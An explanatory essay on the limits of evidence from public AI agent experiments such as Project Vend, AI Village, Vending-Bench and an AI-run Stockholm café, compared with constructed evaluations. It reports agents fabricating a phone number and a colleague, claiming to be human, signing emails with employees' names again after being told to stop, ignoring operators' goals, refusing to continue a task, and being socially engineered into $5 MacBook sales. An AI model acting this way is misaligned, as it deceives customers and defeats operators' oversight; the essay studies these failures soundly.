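# What public AI agent experiments can show, compared with constructed evaluations

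## What are public agent experiments and constructed evaluations?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to work towards a goal step by step. A chatbot stops after answering a question, whereas an agent can open a web page, read it, fill in a form, read the result and carry on, in some cases for months.

Evidence about how agents behave comes mostly from public experiments and constructed evaluations. In a public agent experiment, an organisation runs an agent for days, weeks or months in a real or open setting, such as a shop or the internet, and the public watches or reads about it afterwards. In a constructed evaluation, researchers design the situation and the scoring in advance, and they can repeat the test as often as their budget allows. Constructed evaluations are much older and supply most of the well-known figures on AI progress. Public agent experiments became common in 2025,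 when models became able to run a shop, though badly.

### An agent at work

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers told an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Publishing an app there requires certificates, a privacy policy, many forms and a review by Apple. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. On its own, a model like this only takes in text and images and outputs text. It becomes an agent through a scaffold, which is everything around the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory, any other agents and the schedule. The team used the OpenClaw scaffold and gave the agent a virtual Mac, an email account and developer accounts. After the app was submitted for review, the scaffold ran the agent every five minutes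 to check for updates from Apple.

Most scaffolds run on a similar loop. The public FAQ for AI Village, a project in which agents share a group chat, describes its version. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing a description of its situation, a list of tools, its own notes and the latest events. The model replies with a single action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or posting a message. A server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends the next prompt. Because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, about every 40 actions the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what to keep, and a new session starts from those notes. Sometimes an agent leaves its Twitter account out of the notes and never tweets again. Mistakes can also get into the notes and affect what the agent does weeks later, a problem called error persistence.

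A run is one continuous deployment of one agent setup, from start to end or reset. The app run lasted ten days. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes for $25, then spent roughly $975 checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers kept a log, a record of what the agent read, reasoned, wrote and did. In it, they found that the agent had made up a phone number that Apple's review form required. At another point in the run, it had asked for help when it could not find its login details. Apple still approved the app, which has a sound switch that does nothing.

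The phone number incident is an episode, meaning a bounded part of a run that someone singles out and tells as a story. Judging by the bill, most of the rest of that log consists of status checks.

### From question-and-answer tests to open-world runs

Constructed evaluations vary a great deal in how much of the world they let in. Kapoor and colleagues arrange AI tests on a gradient with five levels:

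1. Question-and-answer tests, such as MMLU and GPQA. They cover a lot of knowledge cheaply, often in multiple-choice form, but hardly anyone uses a model by setting it multiple-choice questions.
2. Open-ended chat tests, such as WildBench, which catch more nuance over a single exchange or a short conversation.
3. Agent benchmarks that score only the outcome. SWE-bench, for instance, gives an agent a real bug in a software project and checks whether its fix passes the tests. How the agent got there does not count.
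4. Agent benchmarks with log analysis, where researchers also read how the agent succeeded or failed. The tasks still come from a fixed set and still run in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment.
5. Open-world evaluations, the authors' name for long, messy, real-world tasks that people judge by reading a few runs closely.

The case for going up the gradient rests on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Scores can overstate a model's ability, because developers can train on tasks that are specified tightly enough for automatic grading. Scores can also understate it, since an agent that could do the job may fail because a website showed it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots.

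Kapoor and colleagues use five criteria to place an evaluation at the open-world end of the spectrum. The setting is live, with real users or services. The work would take a person days or weeks. There are only one or a few tasks. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. The results are judged mainly by reading the logs closely, rather than by a single average score. Kapoor and colleagues classify an evaluation by its overall pattern across these criteria, not by any one of them.

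The criterion about people stepping in reflects the researchers' aim of finding the most an agent can do once someone has cleared away incidental obstacles. They want to know this because what is barely possible today may soon be common. In the app run, people stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules, the team's own requirement to approve the release, and a software crash. The researchers counted only the fifth, for lost login details, against the agent. This approach is a sensible way to get early warning of a capability, but a less obvious way to learn how an agent typically behaves.

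The border is blurred in practice. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional work tasks, changes level depending on who does the marking. With expert human graders it comes close to an open-world evaluation, and with a language model as the grader it works like an outcome-only benchmark. Claude Plays Pokémon, in which Anthropic's model played a children's video game on a livestream, never leaves the game, so it fails the criterion of a live setting. Kapoor and colleagues count it all the same, as a single long task with human intervention and a qualitative verdict. (Their own survey gives the human role in it as "setup-only", so even that is not tidy.)

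In Y Combinator's more recent *Agents in Games* (2026), fifty GPT-6.1 Sol agents spent three hours in the building game Minecraft with one instruction, to build a thriving civilisation. Viewers could follow a later colony of 25 agents live. The goal was very open-ended, but the experiment was close to a constructed test because the session lasted only three hours and the operators could restart the game world at will.

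"Public agent experiment" and "open-world evaluation" therefore overlap but are not the same. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of agents write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. This was an open-world evaluation by these criteria, even though it had no customers or livestream.

### The main public experiments

Andon Labs, which appears several times below, is a start-up that tests agents by putting them in charge of businesses.

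| Experiment | Operator | Start | Setting | Models | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Anthropic | February 2025 | The game *Pokémon Red*, live on Twitch | Claude 3.7 Sonnet at first | Weeks |
| AI Village | AI Digest | 1 April 2025 | A shared group chat and a computer with internet access for each agent; usually a new goal every week or so | At first Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o; 27 agents from several developers by summer 2026 | Every weekday; over a year of transcripts by mid-2026 |
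| Project Vend | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Spring 2025 | A small shop in Anthropic's office, later several locations | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then newer models | Weeks in the first phase; a second phase followed |
| San Francisco store, Stockholm café, radio stations | Andon Labs | 2026 for the store | A street shop with human employees; a café; broadcasting | In the store, "Luna", an agent based on Claude | A three-year lease on the store |

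In the shops and the café, agents deal with people who have no stake in the experiment's success. The AI managers of a real café and shop handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. In a survey of the evidence on AI timelines, Wiblin (2026) counts these two experiments among the best attempts so far to measure the gap between clean and messy tasks.

AI Village has the longest record of the four, and it has changed the most. In its first 30 days, described in Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, four agents worked about two hours a day to raise money for a charity of their choice. They raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. The operators replaced models as better ones came out, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed throughout. Until August 2025, any viewer could write in the group chat. Viewers helped the agents when they got stuck, but also distracted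 them, for example by getting them to watch cat videos. The operators then closed the chat to viewers. They now send perhaps one to four steering messages a week, and agents must ask for approval before contacting anyone who has not written to them first.

By the summer of 2026, the project had 27 agents running eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Kozobarich, an outside observer, calls it closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment. That seems right, though the operators sometimes build something like a test inside it. In one week's game, each agent secretly rolled a virtual die every morning, and an agent that rolled a one became a saboteur for the day.

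These changes make the Village hard to treat as one run. Each agent has a long run of its own, because its notes carry over from goal to goal, but who it works with, its working hours and the rules of the chat have all changed along the way. The operators admit that they notice only a fraction of what happens. They have opened the full transcripts to researchers, and by November 2026 they were offering grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying them, according to AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers*.

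### What Kokotajlo hoped a village would reveal

The idea came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. He originally proposed livestreaming 100 agents, each with its own computer and goals. After the first season, he argued in *My pitch for the AI Village* that AI safety funders should spend about $4 million a year on it. He called the figure a wild guess and gave $100,000 himself.

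He compared the Village to a well-known row of pictures in which successive versions of the image generator Midjourney answer the same prompt. The pictures show progress more clearly than a table of scores, and he thought the Village would do the same for agents. He called it a qualitative benchmark of what agents can do in the real world and what they tend to do there, and also "kinda an anti-benchmark", since nobody breaks the work down for the agents beforehand. He expected scientists to learn new things from it and the public to start paying attention. In the discussion below the post, he said he wanted to watch agents do philosophy, make political and ethical decisions that are not obvious, and try to examine their own values. He thought it would waste the project if agents only did what any start-up's product demo could do. He expected to learn about as much from the Village over the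 next few years as from METR, the research group whose estimates of how long a task agents can complete are among the most cited figures in the field.

Some readers thought the project would do harm. One reply argued that measurements of capability are probably bad by default unless their makers work to stop AI companies from using them as a target. On this view, the Village was building the tools for open-world evaluations at scale, and its success would attract imitators who care less about safety. Another reply cited ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that gave researchers a common score to compete on and helped start the present AI boom. Kokotajlo had raised a version of this worry himself, but he responded by asking whether he should then suppress information about what AI can do. The objector said that this missed the point, because sharing what people already know is different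 from building a mechanism that gives companies a quick, repeatable signal to optimize for.

If repeatability is the danger, the Village of 2025 was fairly harmless, because it was slow and unscored, and nobody could run the same week twice. The objection has more force against attempts to turn what happens there into scored, repeatable tests, which researchers need if they want to measure anything. Kapoor and colleagues point out that leading evaluation platforms, such as Harbor, already double as training platforms. I see no way around this trade-off, because any good test of agents can also be used to train them.

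### Can it happen, how often, and why?

A reader who hears about the made-up phone number could take it to support three quite different claims.

The weakest claim is that an agent can do such a thing, and one genuine log is enough to support it. Such a log is an existence proof, which shows that something can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

Prevalence is how often a behaviour occurs in a defined set of situations, such as forms that demand a detail the agent does not have. Estimating it requires counting cases across that set, so a single app submission is not enough. The Village provides much more data, which MATS's *AI Village* page describes as thousands of hours of reasoning, messages and actions, but its situations are whichever ones happened to arise. The agents also read one another's messages, so if ten agents hold the same false belief, nine may have copied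 it from the first. The operators wanted to show people what agents can do, not estimate rates, so they chose a single canonical run over many repetitions.

The cause of an agent's behavior is the hardest thing to establish. Claude Opus 4.6 may tend to fill gaps with plausible inventions, or something in the scaffold may have discouraged it from asking. Kapoor and colleagues suspect their own instructions, because they had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. The same difficulty comes up with goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given without anyone telling it to change. An agent that leaves its task after three weeks may have drifted, but it may also have lost the goal from its notes or followed a suggestion in a stranger's email. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change one thing and run the agent again. One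 way is a forked replay, in which they copy a real run's history at a chosen moment and continue it many times in simulation.

Constructed evaluations suit this kind of work because the designer can hold everything else constant. Their weakness is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, which may change its behavior. Kapoor and colleagues did not try to hide the test from their agent. They argued that capable models increasingly recognize tests anyway, and that an agent that gets an app into the App Store has shown it can do so, whatever it believed at the time. That argument is reasonable for the app, but it does not cover the phone number. An agent that knows someone is counting its requests for help may invent a number it would otherwise have asked for, and we cannot tell from one log whether that happened here.

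## What can a single run prove?

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a much stranger episode than the made-up phone number. A copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout, and people from Andon Labs restocked it. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked over Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees.

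On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation it had supposedly had about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no Sarah worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius's replies turned hostile and it threatened to look for "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

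The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees answered that a language model can't wear clothes. Claudius then tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. At some point it noticed that it was April 1. Its notes recorded another invention, a meeting with security in which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. It gave the baffled staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

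### What the log settles

This model, in this setup, claimed to be human from one day into the next, invented a colleague, and later invented a meeting to explain its behavior. The run proves that such behavior is possible, and a second run with a different result would not change that.

Anthropic published part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the scaffold gives the model, and one line of it told Claudius that it was "a digital agent". The log therefore also shows that such a line does not always prevent this kind of confusion.

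Researchers can also rule out some causes from a single log. Anthropic says that no part of the episode was a staff joke, and the trouble started on 31 March. April Fool's Day is therefore unlikely to have triggered it, though it seems to have given Claudius a way out of it.

Anthropic does not know what triggered the confusion or how Claudius recovered. There are many possible causes, any or none of which may have mattered. The same prompt that called Claudius a digital agent also called it the owner of the business and gave it a name, an email address and a "home office". Some of what it had been told was false: messages presented to it as email went through Slack, its email tool could not reach the outside world, and the wholesalers it wrote to were really Andon Labs. Anthropic calls these features "somewhat deceptive" and says that Claudius discovered some of them. By then the agent had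 also been running for weeks, with customers trying to make it misbehave from the start.

Even "identity crisis" is an interpretation. The log contains text in which the agent claims to be a person, and a model that has slipped into playing a role would write much the same text. (Anthropic itself describes the middle of the episode as roleplay.)

Anthropic declined to predict an economy full of agents with such crises "based on this one example", but it did conclude that models are unpredictable when they run for a long time on a long history. That seems fair, because a single surprise is enough to show that the model's developers did not foresee it, but not how often surprises happen.

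### One out of one

If a share *p* of month-long runs of this exact setup would contain such an episode, the probability of seeing one in a single run is *p*. The usual 95% interval includes every value of *p* for which a result at least this extreme has a probability of 2.5% or more. With one run, the interval is 2.5% to 100%.

If all of *n* runs show the behaviour, the lower end of the interval is 0.025 to the power 1/*n*. If none of them does, the upper end is one minus that number. Mixed results take a little more work, but the same rule gives these intervals:

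| Runs that show the behaviour | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 0 of 1 | 0% to 97.5% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.5% to 72% |
| 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 0 of 7 | 0% to 41% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |

So the one observed run rules out only rates below one run in forty. Even that is generous, because the calculation assumes that somebody chose the behaviour and the run before seeing the result. Anthropic did not set out to measure how often Claudius would claim to be wearing a blazer. If Claudius had made some other strange claim, that would have been the episode instead. Behaviour odd enough to write up could be very common even if this particular delusion is very rare, and one run cannot separate the two rates.

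Other deployments add a little evidence. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had seven vending machines in various offices by that month, had used six models and had served more than 500 people. None of the eight examples in the report shows an agent that mistakes itself for a human. Even if the seven machines counted as seven comparable runs without a recurrence, the true rate could still be as high as 41%. The actual evidence is weaker, because the models differed, Andon Labs had improved the scaffold, and the report gives selected examples without claiming to list every incident.

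It does contain a case similar to Sarah. An agent based on the small open model gpt-oss-20b told a customer that a dedicated team set its prices. When asked for names, it reasoned that it should not fabricate real ones, then supplied four. A case closer to the blazer incident occurred in AI Village. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that agents in early 2025 occasionally took themselves for humans and planned events that they would attend in person. Those agents had a different scaffold and different tasks, so the confusion probably does not come only from a quirk of the shop, but none of these cases shows how often such errors occur.

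### Thousands of steps, one observation

When an agent runs a shop for a month, each step it takes depends on what it has already read and written, so one early mistake can determine everything after it. The many messages in its log therefore can't be counted as independent data points.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simulation that led to Project Vend. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages, paying a fee of $2 a day. In the shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent assumed an order had arrived because its delivery date had come. It tried to stock goods that were still on their way and got an error. It decided that the business was failing, announced its closure, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. At message 391 it refused to carry on,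 and the run continued to message 1,076 without any more business. That run contains hundreds of failures if each message is counted separately, but it may contain only one mistake that could have gone the other way.

The worst run with OpenAI's o3-mini is similar. The agent began typing the names of its tools as ordinary text, which does not run them, and made no proper tool call in the remaining 1,300 or so messages.

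Statisticians who survey people in clusters, such as pupils within schools, correct for the similarity between members of a cluster. The effective number of independent observations is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* measures how much more alike two observations from the same cluster are than two from different clusters. If a run is the cluster and its steps are the observations, 2,000 steps are worth about ten independent observations when *ρ* is 0.1 and about two when *ρ* is 0.5. Making the run longer hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*. Nor can *ρ* be estimated from one run, because that requires comparing runs.

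Repeated behavior within a single run is still good evidence of a habit in that particular instance. Claudius gave discount codes to many customers on many occasions. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where "99% of your customers" were staff, Claudius agreed and announced the end of the codes, but was offering them again within days. The blazer came up only once, so it doesn't show a habit.

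### Five runs of the same shop

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, so their results show what a single run would have suggested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,217.93, but its worst run ended at $476, less than the $500 it started with. This looks like the FBI run, in which the agent's last tally of its funds was also $476. The paper doesn't give the best result, but only three of the five runs ended with a gain. The other two must have finished at $500 or less, so the three profitable runs averaged about $3,375, and the best ended with at least that much.

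Someone who ran Sonnet once would therefore have had a two-in-five chance of concluding that it cannot run a vending machine at all. Otherwise, they would probably have been impressed.

Single runs are even less reliable for comparing models. Sonnet's average was more than twice o3-mini's $906.86, but o3-mini made a gain in four of its five runs. If a researcher had run each model once, there would have been 25 possible pairings of results. Eight of these pair one of Sonnet's two bad runs with one of o3-mini's four good ones, so there was at least a 32% chance that the comparison would have ranked o3-mini above Sonnet.

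A single lucky run could also have made Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which usually failed, look as good as a person. Four of its five runs failed within days without a sale. The average net worth across all five was $571.85, so the other run must have ended above $850, more than the $844.05 that the one human who tried the task finished with.

The human score also comes from a single run. Backlund and Petersson expect people to vary much less than models, which is a reasonable guess based partly on the participant telling them that bankruptcy was very unlikely however many times they played.

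Five runs are also few, since three gains out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 15% and 95%. But comparing runs and models showed the researchers that failures usually began with the same small error, reading an expected delivery date as proof of arrival. A reader with only the FBI log might have blamed the failure on paranoia in Sonnet. The repeated runs also let the researchers test whether agents fail when their memory fills up. Across nine models, the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped were barely correlated (0.167), and Sonnet kept selling for about 51 days after its memory was full.

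All these models are long out of date, and the benchmark has had many successors. *AutoVend* (2026) lists tests built around online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket, as well as a second Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year. Newer models may well vary less from run to run, but running each one once would not show whether they do.

### One memory per model

The Village's operators name a related weakness in their own project, which is that each model has only one persistent instance, with one memory. Tekofsky gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent that ended up believing it was trapped. During a contest to sell merchandise, it kept misclicking and logged each misclick in its notes as a bug in the interface, so it came to expect that the next misclick would be a bug too. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same pattern. Nobody can tell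 from the Village, because it had only one copy.

A process is path-dependent when early accidents shape what follows. A simple model is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After a thousand draws, the share of red balls hardly changes, but the level at which it settles varies from urn to urn and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Watching one urn for longer therefore gives a more precise estimate of where that urn will settle, but doesn't help predict where another will.

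An agent that rereads its own notes behaves like the urn whenever recording an error makes it more likely to record another. In that case, someone who watches one Gemini agent for months learns a lot about that agent but not much about the model. Bringing back a retired agent doesn't start an independent run either, because agents return to the Village with their memories intact.

The operators have tried a few side experiments, including one based on a contest to play as many games as possible. In the original contest, agents announced in the group chat which games they were beating, and others copied their choices. When the operators repeated the contest without the chat, each agent kept playing the first game it had chosen. The repeat is much better evidence that the chat caused the switching than any number of extra days in the original contest would have been.

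### A café under new management

Long public runs often continue after their first model is replaced, so it is natural to compare results before and after the change. Andon Labs opened its Stockholm café in April 2026 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the manager, under the name Mona. Petersson (2026) reported in *Vending-Bench*, a talk to AI engineers, that by early June the café had spent $15,000 with suppliers and taken in $9,000, a loss of about $6,000 before fixed costs. Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and results improved modestly in June.

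Petersson said that GPT-5.5 seemed to be the better café manager, but that the environment was too messy to tell. Newspapers had written about the café when it opened, and GPT-5.5 never had to deal with the launch.

The early figures support his point. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks. More than a quarter of that came from two deals that probably wouldn't have happened without the publicity. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name. Publicity may also have brought in more people who wanted to trick the manager, perhaps including the customer who claimed a 99% discount and got instructions from Gemini on how to redeem it at the till. The publicity around the launch could therefore have helped or hurt Gemini's figures,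 and no one knows by how much.

Costs are also hard to compare. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* noted in May that much of the starting budget had gone on one-time setup costs. Gemini had also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, and a successor that inherits those supplies has less to buy. The steepest part of the loss came in mid-April, after which the line on Petersson's chart rose and fell. Comparing Gemini's whole term with GPT-5.5's first month therefore compares a period that includes the launch with an ordinary month. Comparing Gemini's May with GPT-5.5's June would be fairer, though it would still cover only one month for each model.

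Regression to the mean may also explain the improvement. Andon Labs changed the model after a bad stretch, and bad stretches tend to be followed by better ones whichever model is running the café. The improvement also did not make the café a success. By November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that the bill for running the model often matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

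The San Francisco store's results are also hard to attribute to any one model. Petersson's dashboard shows the store's bank balance falling from about $100,000 to $66,612 between March and late June, but three versions of Claude took turns running it during that time, and the largest drop was rent. The second phase of Project Vend has a similar problem, because Anthropic upgraded the model and adjusted the setup together.

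Opening two cafés on the same day would be a better test, as would having the models take turns running one café, a week at a time in random order. In the second design, each week's manager would still inherit the previous manager's leftover stock.

### The case for single cases

Some social scientists think the demand for large samples goes too far. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, argues that one case can support a general claim if the researcher chooses it well. He describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents cause brain damage in workers. The clinic picked a workplace that followed every safety rule, rather than sampling workplaces at random. If workers suffered damage there, workers at less careful firms very probably did too. Flyvbjerg calls this a critical case. A single case can also refute a universal claim, as one black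 swan refutes "all swans are white".

A single agent episode can refute a universal claim, but few people believe that agents never lie or never lose track of what they are doing. The refutation matters most when somebody is relying on a specific safeguard, such as the line in Claudius's prompt. Telling an agent to stop is another such safeguard, and it is evidently not reliable on its own. At the café, Mona signed emails to the alcohol licensing authority with an employee's name, and after being told to stop, it did so again with a different employee's name.

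Critical cases are harder to find. Anthropic's reason for choosing a shop comes close to Flyvbjerg's logic. The company argued that a shop was a fairly straightforward business, so failure would suggest that AI management was not coming soon. Claudius did fail, but the shop was less straightforward than it looked. Customers talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and a staff fridge next door offered free Coke Zero. Anthropic then argued almost the reverse of its original claim, that AI middle managers were plausibly coming soon, because better tools and prompts could fix many of the failures.

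Flyvbjerg made a similar discovery when he studied how rational planning fares against political power in the Danish city of Aalborg. He chose Aalborg because he thought that if planning lost there, it would lose anywhere. Halfway through, he realised that the city's business lobby was unusually strong, which made Aalborg an extreme case rather than a critical one. The identity crisis looks extreme in the same way. Claudius had repeated reminders of what it was, both in its prompt and from the staff, which should have made confusion unlikely, but the false information and the long history may have made it likely.

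Flyvbjerg may be right that extreme cases are often the most informative because they bring more of the underlying mechanisms into play, but the mechanism in this case is still unknown. A deeper problem with critical cases for agents is that nobody can reliably say which conditions are easy. The solvent study works because everyone agrees that more exposure is worse. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, which should have made the business easier, sales did not rise. When they gave the agent a larger memory, it did worse. Without knowing whether a condition helps or hurts an agent, nobody can infer from the result in one setting that a harsher setting would produce the same result.

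Medicine offers a stricter standard. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, list circumstances in which one well-documented patient proves that a drug caused the harm:

- The harm consists of the drug itself, as with a kidney stone made of it.
- The injury has a location or pattern specific to the drug, such as tissue damage where a chemotherapy drug leaked.
- A test on the patient reproduces the reaction, for example by applying the drug to the skin and shining ultraviolet light on it.
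- The microbe that infected the patient is the same one that the product contained.

A log clearly shows what the agent did, because the words in it are the agent's own output. It is harder to tell from a log why the agent did it. The Simpsons' address came from Claudius's training data unless somebody typed it to Claudius, which the full log would show. But that explains only one detail of the episode, not why the episode happened. Aronson and Hauben make the same distinction for kidney stones. When a stone is made of a drug, the drug's role is clear, but a stone that contains only a little of the drug may have formed for other reasons.

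A single run can show where an error that spread between agents began. When OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and the other Village agents began to act on it, the belief had an obvious source. Stronger evidence of a cause comes from making the effect happen again, which is usually missing from agent episodes. Doctors sometimes do this by giving a patient the suspected drug a second time, which they call rechallenge. Anthropic reports no attempt to reproduce its agent's confusion. Andon Labs withdrew Gemini from the café and things improved, but it has not reported putting Gemini back to see whether they got worse. For agents, the closest equivalent to rechallenge is replaying an episode many times from a copy of the log.

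Aronson and Hauben say that measuring the risk takes independent data, even for anecdotes they consider decisive. Regulators have often acted without waiting for such data. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* reviewed withdrawals between 1953 and 2013 and found case reports among the evidence for 71% of them, though the share has fallen to 35% since 2000.

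A single incident can also justify a safeguard that takes little effort. Some people copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded one of the vending-machine agents to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a human still had to approve the purchase. Andon Labs did not need to know how often customers try this to decide to keep requiring human approval for high-stakes actions.

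## Do weeks-long runs reveal goal drift that short tests miss?

Some failures, most obviously goal drift, may take weeks to appear, which is one reason to run an agent that long. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift builds up from actions that each look plausible at the time. This makes it hard to catch as it happens.

An observer who wants to call something drift has to know what the goal was, that the agent pursued it at first, and that it later pursued something else. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, judge this from behaviour alone and make no claims about what goes on inside the model. Several other things look much the same from outside:

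- **Forgetting the instruction.** The Village's operators told Gemini 2.5 Pro to assume that a failed click was its own mistake. According to Binksmith, in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, it did better while that advice stood at the top of its notes. After many rewritings the advice dropped out, and Gemini went back to blaming bugs.
- **Failing at the task.** During a games week in June 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote "protocols" for other agents' games, and an automated system nudged it six times for idling, as AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) recounts. DeepSeek is a text-only model that could not see most of the games.
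- **Misreading a vague goal.** In November 2025 the Village's goal was to start a Substack and "join the blogosphere". Ten agents started blogs, but *The Best Lack All Conviction* found their adherence to the second half "spottier". It is hard to say when an agent has stopped joining the blogosphere.
- **Distraction by other agents.** In a debate week in September 2025, the agents gave up debating to document supposed bugs together, although an operator kept telling them to debate, according to AI Digest's timeline.

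Sensible adaptation can also look like drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers have no agreed criterion for distinguishing an agent that changes its priorities in response to new intelligence from one that is no longer pursuing what its commander wanted.

### o3 and the missing spreadsheet

The Village's clearest candidate for goal drift comes from 18 to 22 August 2025, when seven agents had three hours a day to complete as many games as they could. The kickoff message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025), told them their holiday was over, mentioned the environmental-data project they had started during it, and asked them to update their memories for the new goal. About half an hour later, OpenAI's o3 was searching its browser history for a spreadsheet from that project.

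The operators told o3 to follow the goal. It played one session of the number puzzle 2048, said it would keep playing, and then went back to the spreadsheet for the rest of the week. o3 had also strayed from the goal in the contest to run the most profitable merchandise store, which began in late June. For the first few days, it opened no store and gave its rivals technical support, much of it made up, until the operators reminded it of the goal.

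GPT-5 spent a day and a half of the same five days making a scoresheet for the games contest and trying to share it, and the rest playing Minesweeper badly. Binksmith called the scoresheet work a "brief foray". By the end of the year, Tekofsky described both o3 and GPT-5 as "notorious" for neglecting their goals to work on spreadsheets "for weeks on end". The published episodes support that judgement much better for o3 than for GPT-5, whose scoresheet at least concerned the contest.

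The record makes some explanations of o3's week unlikely:

- **Forgetting** does not fit. Kozobarich explains that the scaffold puts the current goal into the prompt at the start of each session, and o3 had also copied the goal into its notes.
- **Vagueness** does not fit either, since the message named the old project and told the agents to move on.
- **Failing at the task** explains little. No agent won the contest by completing a game, in Binksmith's judgement, but the others kept trying.
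- **Distraction by other agents** is harder to dismiss. The project was a joint one, and during the holiday o3 had been the only agent able to open a form that the others needed. It therefore had a reason to repair the sharing settings, though by then the others had moved on to games. The full log would show whether any of them still asked for the file.

Binksmith suggests two causes: o3 "seems to really love spreadsheets", and its notes still contained old to-do items, which it later treated as active. The second cause resembles what *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls state drift, in which an agent has the current facts but acts on an outdated version. If that is right, o3 was still pursuing the previous project rather than drifting away from the games, which it had barely started.

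(Binksmith thought that the spreadsheet probably did not exist. Tekofsky, in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, reports that it did, and that o3 had forgotten to name it.)

There may still have been drift over a longer period. During the goal before the holiday, when the agents designed and took their own benchmark, o3 introduced itself as the "custodian" of the master scoresheet. By its retirement in November, its notes listed its role as "DevOps custodian", according to AI Digest's *o3*. Tekofsky describes a "continuous drift" that arises because agents write the notes that later prompt them. An agent that keeps describing itself in its notes as the keeper of the spreadsheets may gradually start to treat that as its job, whatever the week's goal is.

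AI Digest's profile also dates o3's long scroll through a spreadsheet's version history to days 132 to 143 of the Village. Those days cover the end of the benchmark goal, the holiday and the games week, so much the same activity would have been on task, then optional, then off task. The dates need checking against the log because an AI model wrote the summary, and it places o3's search for a document from 15 August on a day that was 11 August, four days before the document's date.

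The operators could separate o3's habits from the effects of its accumulated notes by giving the same goal to a copy with no history. In Thing of Things' *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky describes starting "side villages" where agents have fresh memories, and using one to see how different models respond when asked to open a Twitter account. She does not mention using one to test for the spreadsheet habit. GPT-5 provides a rough substitute for that test because it joined on the first day of the games contest with no old to-do items and began a spreadsheet within the hour. This is weak evidence that the models share a tendency, and Tekofsky says that the later GPT-5.2 has not abandoned goals in this way.

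### Claudius and the discount codes

Claudius went back to offering discount codes days after announcing their end, but this is a weaker candidate for goal drift. The prompt gave it the goal to "generate profits", while ending the codes was its own plan, and dropping that plan doesn't show that it abandoned the goal.

Forgetting could explain this. Claudius relied on notes, and Anthropic says that learning and memory were "substantial challenges". If the announcement never reached the notes, the next customer who asked for a code met an agent with no such policy. (The agent that runs Andon Labs' San Francisco store similarly forgot its own attendance policy.)

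Claudius was also bad at making money. When a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. Anthropic speculates that its training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. That would explain the discounts it gave, but not its failure to take the Irn-Bru offer, since nobody was haggling with it then.

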